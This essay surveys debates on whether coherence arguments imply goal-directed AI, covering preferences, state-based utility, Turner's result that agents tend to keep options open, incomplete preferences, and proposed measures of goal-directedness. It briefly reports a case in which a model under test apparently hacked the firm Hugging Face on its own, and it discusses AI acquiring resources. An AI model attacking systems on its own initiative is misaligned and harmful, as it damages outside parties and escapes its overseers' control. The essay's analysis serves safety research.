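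In her example, a software assistant buys somebody a gym membership. It offers $5 a week, agrees to pay $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evenings only, which is more expensive and more limited than the $5 membership. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and weighs the two differently from one deal to the next, it has failed by its own standards. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to.

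Some people doubt that preferences exist apart from behaviour, so Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. For now the cars do the same thing, so the same utility function fits both. But we can expect the arguing couple to agree eventually and drive off.

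Grace expects agents that fix their inconsistencies to become more goal-directed. For example, an agent with no settled price for a red ball might sometimes buy one for fifteen blue balls and sometimes sell one for ten. Each time it does both, it loses five blue balls. She thinks it will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and is much less likely to start valuing an elaborate sequence of purchases that matches its old behaviour. It will then want roughly what it wanted before, but waste less in getting it.

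This seems right for an agent that already wants something. But Grace suggests that what makes something inside an agent a preference may be its tendency to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That tendency is already a weak form of goal-directedness, so her argument explains how weak or conflicting goals might become strong ones, but not how the twitching robot would acquire a goal. She accepts that coherence arguments may not apply to a creature with nothing like preferences.

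Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure to become coherent is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to respond to it and still make the Allais choices. An agent may have preferences that are odd but consistent, such as valuing a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. It has no reason of its own to change these preferences, though its owner might want to change them. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have wasted money.

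### Utility that depends only on the state of the world

Kosoy proposes letting utility depend on the state of the environment instead of on the agent's own behaviour. After a round of trades, the fruit trader has the same possessions but three cents less. If more money is better, keeping the first apple would have given it higher utility, so its trades don't maximise utility. Similarly, if twitching doesn't affect the environment, no function of this kind can rank twitching above lying still.

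The result depends on what we include in the environment. If a camera is filming the robot, the film is part of the environment and records every twitch, so a utility function could assign 1 to that film and 0 to any other. One commenter on Shah's post suggested excluding any record of the agent's actions from the state.

The restriction also affects how a typical utility maximiser behaves. The AI researcher Alex Turner proved, for a simplified kind of environment, that most reward functions on states lead a far-sighted agent towards places from which it can reach more final states. For example, a robot might have a choice between entering a cupboard and entering a hall. From the hall, it must go on to one of three rooms. The cupboard leads nowhere, but the robot can make any of three movements inside it.

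If we give each of the four final places a random utility, each is equally likely to be the best, so entering the hall is the best choice three times out of four. But three complete histories begin with the cupboard and three begin with the hall, so if we give each history a random utility instead, each choice is best half the time. A random utility function therefore favours keeping options open if it depends only on where the robot ends up, but not if it depends on everything the robot does.

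Turner acknowledges that people don't choose reward functions for AI systems at random. Shah asks a more basic question: why should we expect an AI to care only about states? People often care about more than states. The mother who tossed a coin for the treat wanted her children to have a fair chance, and we can't tell whether she tossed it just by seeing which child has the treat.

Shah also mentions Google Maps, which searches for a good route but doesn't try to obtain more computers or clear other cars off the road. Kosoy replies that Google Maps works only within a model of the world that people gave it, and that a system that builds its own detailed model would discover that resources are useful. Kosoy also thinks it makes little difference if people carry out the system's plans, because someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is an extension of the machine.

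### Is there a theorem at all?

In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or accept avoidable losses. Losses don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Other results show that someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but these results don't restrict preferences. The *complete class theorem* concerns policies that are worse than an alternative whatever happens, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

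Arguments like the one about fruit could supply what is missing, but Thornley points out that they need further assumptions, and he concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer either. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have a *preferential gap*. No utility function can then describe their preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar.

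Such a person could lose money through swaps that don't go against their preferences. They could start with the egg and a dollar, swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But their preferences don't require them to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album, which avoids the loss without going against any of their preferences.

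Johan Gustafsson, who has defended the axioms with arguments about such losses, objected that this policy is unreasonable. He argued that once the person has the album, the egg and dollar are no longer available, and the egg alone is no worse than anything still on offer. Thornley replied that he was asking what advanced AI systems will do, not what they rationally should do. That seems a fair answer, because a machine that remembers what it has turned down can use this information even if doing so is unreasonable.

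Thornley describes a test that could show that such an agent has incomplete preferences. The agent takes the egg instead of the album, then agrees to exchange the egg for the album, so it doesn't seem to prefer either. We then offer it the egg and a dollar in return for the album. An indifferent agent would accept, so a refusal shows that the agent's preferences are incomplete. The test works only if we already know something about what the agent's preferences concern, because otherwise a utility function over whole histories fits these choices too.

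Thornley's agent therefore still has a trivial utility function, like any agent with a definite policy, but it has no utility function for eggs and albums, which is the kind we could learn something from. One critic doubted that a powerful and useful AI would have preferences like these. Others thought incomplete preferences might be practical, because working out a consistent value for everything takes time, and losses like the fruit trader's usually happen only if somebody offers the right trades in the right order.

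### Training for results

The argument resumed under Shah's post in the second half of 2026, when a commenter complained that Shah had missed how coherence arguments apply in practice. When people train an AI by grading its results, the commenter argued, going round in circles lowers its grade. Training should therefore remove both the circles and any preference over histories that would justify them. The commenter thought this explained an incident in July. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the firm Hugging Face on its own.

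Another commenter replied that the case for danger has to show first that the AI cares about outcomes, and then that a capable AI that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things. Training an AI for results is a good argument for the first step, but coherence isn't, because an agent might want only to act at random without thinking ahead, and be extremely good at it. The commenter strongly expects powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes, but notes that no theorem guarantees this, which may leave people a way to make AI safe.

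Redefining coherence as being good at bringing about future outcomes doesn't help. One participant pointed out that the conclusion then follows partly by definition, and that an agent with other preferences could reply that it doesn't want to bring about future outcomes.

Training probably removes preferences that lower an AI's grade. Suppose engineers grade a delivery robot on how many parcels it delivers by evening. A robot that likes driving in circles will deliver fewer, so training will work against that preference. But if the robot likes turning left whenever two routes are equally fast, it will deliver just as many, so training won't work against that preference. Training also doesn't act on a preference that matters only in situations the robot never meets. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with a system that cares about results, but one incident can't show which other preferences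 training has removed.

### A mouse and some cheese

If being goal-directed is a matter of degree, we could try to measure it. The measure has to exclude the trivial function, or every agent with a definite policy will get the highest possible score.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call a decision goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the agent is optimising that function. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards or away from it. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1.

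To say what the assumption predicts, they consider mice of every level of skill. For each expected utility that a mouse could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it, so as not to assume anything else about the mouse. In this example, such a policy moves towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

Here β measures how reliably the mouse goes for the cheese, and is negative if it tends to avoid it.

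For a policy π and a utility function *U*, the measure is

MEG(π, *U*) = max over β of Σ E[ln πᵦ(*D* given *S*) − ln(1/*n*)].

Here *D* is what the agent does, *S* is what it knows when it decides, *n* is the number of options, and πᵦ is the policy that the assumption predicts for a given β. E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour, and the sum covers all its decisions. MEG, or *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent than random guessing does.

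Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The value of β that predicts it best is ln 2, because e^β is then 2, e^−β is 0.5, and 2/2.5 is 0.8. Its score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

Other mice score as follows:

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Expected utility | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
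| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and a mouse choosing at random wouldn't keep missing the cheese. They mention that we could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. Even then, we couldn't tell from a negative score whether the mouse hates cheese or wants it and is very bad at getting it.

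The score doesn't depend on the size of the utilities, because the best β adjusts to compensate. If the cheese were worth 2 and missing it −2, the best β would halve. The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions, since a longer record can provide more evidence. It is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 6.93 for ten such choices.

### How the measure avoids the trivial function

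The researchers have to decide which features of the world the utility function may depend on. Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so if utility may depend only on getting the cheese, the mouse scores 0. If utility may also depend on which way the mouse goes, a function that assigns 1 to going left predicts its behaviour perfectly, and the mouse scores 0.69.

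MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the agent's own actions out of the utility function. They don't think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would be very informative. A robot that twitches in a fixed sequence gets the highest score if utility may depend on its twitches, but 0 for anything the twitches can't affect. If we treat the twitches as random, with every movement equally likely, the robot scores 0 for every utility function.

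They tested the measure on a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a target without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent act more randomly, its score fell towards 0. They also tested optimal agents while enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the target fell, because more policies now succeeded. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that fitted best, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked as if it wanted those squares in particular.

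This could mislead someone trying to find out what the agent was built to do. The measure can also give very different scores to two almost identical policies if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment.

### Penalising complicated goals

Another way to exclude the trivial function is to penalise functions that have long descriptions, without restricting what utility can depend on. Kosoy suggested this too, arguing that treating a system as having goals is useful only if it shortens the description of its behaviour.

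In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Fernandez similarly calls a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then picked whatever made the robot's actual future come about would be longer and no more accurate. A chess program's moves are usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

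Fernandez also offers a version based on whichever model works best for a particular observer. Shah replied that for many people, the best available model of a laptop is that it wants something, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good reason not to treat every system that seems goal-directed as dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that we may have to work out how a proposed AI would behave before we can tell whether it would be goal-directed in this sense, and then we could check directly whether it would do anything dangerous.

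MacDermott and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues for calculating the probability that a system is an *agent* rather than just a *device*. An agent usually takes the best action for some utility function and occasionally acts at random. Simpler utility functions start with a higher probability.

For example, suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese ten times in a row. An agent that wants cheese, but moves at random a fifth of the time, would go towards it on 90% of moves. Its chance of doing so ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For a device that always moves at random, the chance is 1 in 1,024, so the agent is about 357 times as likely to produce this result. If describing the goal takes five bits more than describing the device, we divide by 2⁵, which leaves odds of about 11 to 1 that the mouse is an agent.

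The trivial function can't get the best score this way. If a robot's ten movements have no pattern, the penalty for listing them cancels the maximum gain from predicting them, as it did with Oesterheld's method.

The answer still depends on which devices we consider. A device that always turns towards the smell of cheese would predict all ten moves with certainty, so it would be a better explanation than the agent if its description were about as short. We could learn more by putting a wall between the mouse and the cheese. A mouse that wants the cheese should try to go round the wall, while the device would keep pushing against it.

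MacDermott's measure doesn't need a penalty for complexity, but someone has to choose what utility may depend on. A penalty would remove the need for that choice, but the result would then depend on the language we use to describe the utility functions.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a policy: picking one at random, or picking a reward function at random and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's score is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. If a trained classifier assigns a 75% probability that a policy came from the second method, and both methods were equally common, the score is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

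They also used *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero in most situations, because earning them should require looking further ahead. In small artificial environments, the best clue that a policy came from such a reward was how rarely it stayed where it was. Policies with high scores also tended to keep more states within reach, as Turner's results suggest. But this partly reflects the rewards the researchers chose. An agent that wanted only to stay at home would probably get a low score, however determined it was.

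### Does the score depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits an observer's model of it, not a property of the system alone.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a mouse looking for cheese where there isn't any. Every route is equally good, so the mouse scores 0 on MacDermott's measure however carefully it searches. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse again scores 0 if utility depends only on where it ends up, but it may score higher if the route matters. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model.

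A score of 0 in these cases isn't really a mistake, because MacDermott and colleagues describe their measure as evidence of goal-directedness and say that a lack of evidence doesn't prove there is no goal. We could learn more about the searching mouse by putting cheese in the grid.

It is harder to say exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or to stop another mouse from having it. The mouse would make the same move under any of these goals, so they all get the same score. An observer could separate some of them by swapping the cheese for bread, but there are always finer distinctions to test, and the observer has to decide which ones matter.

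Another problem arises if a second mouse sees the first walk away from the cheese. The first mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to get rid of its rival. To work out either mouse's best moves, we need to know what each expects the other to do and what each thinks the other expects. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that these calculations quickly become impractical. We can still calculate a score if we treat the other mouse as a fixed part of the environment, but then a clever bluff may look like a failure to pursue the cheese.

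Looking inside a system doesn't necessarily reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that their weights share no recognisable pattern. Xu and Rivera had some success with classifiers for language models, which is compatible with this result because their classifiers looked at the models' internal activity instead of their raw weights.

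Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an observer has to choose the environment, the possible goals and what utility may depend on. But two observers who agree on these will calculate the same score for the same mouse. They can also use a goal to predict what the mouse will do when somebody moves the cheese, and then check the prediction.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations and watch what they do, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. This could reveal dangerous behaviour that no one had thought to include in a list of goals. But we would still have to choose which situations to simulate, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people may later use the systems in ways the simulations didn't cover.
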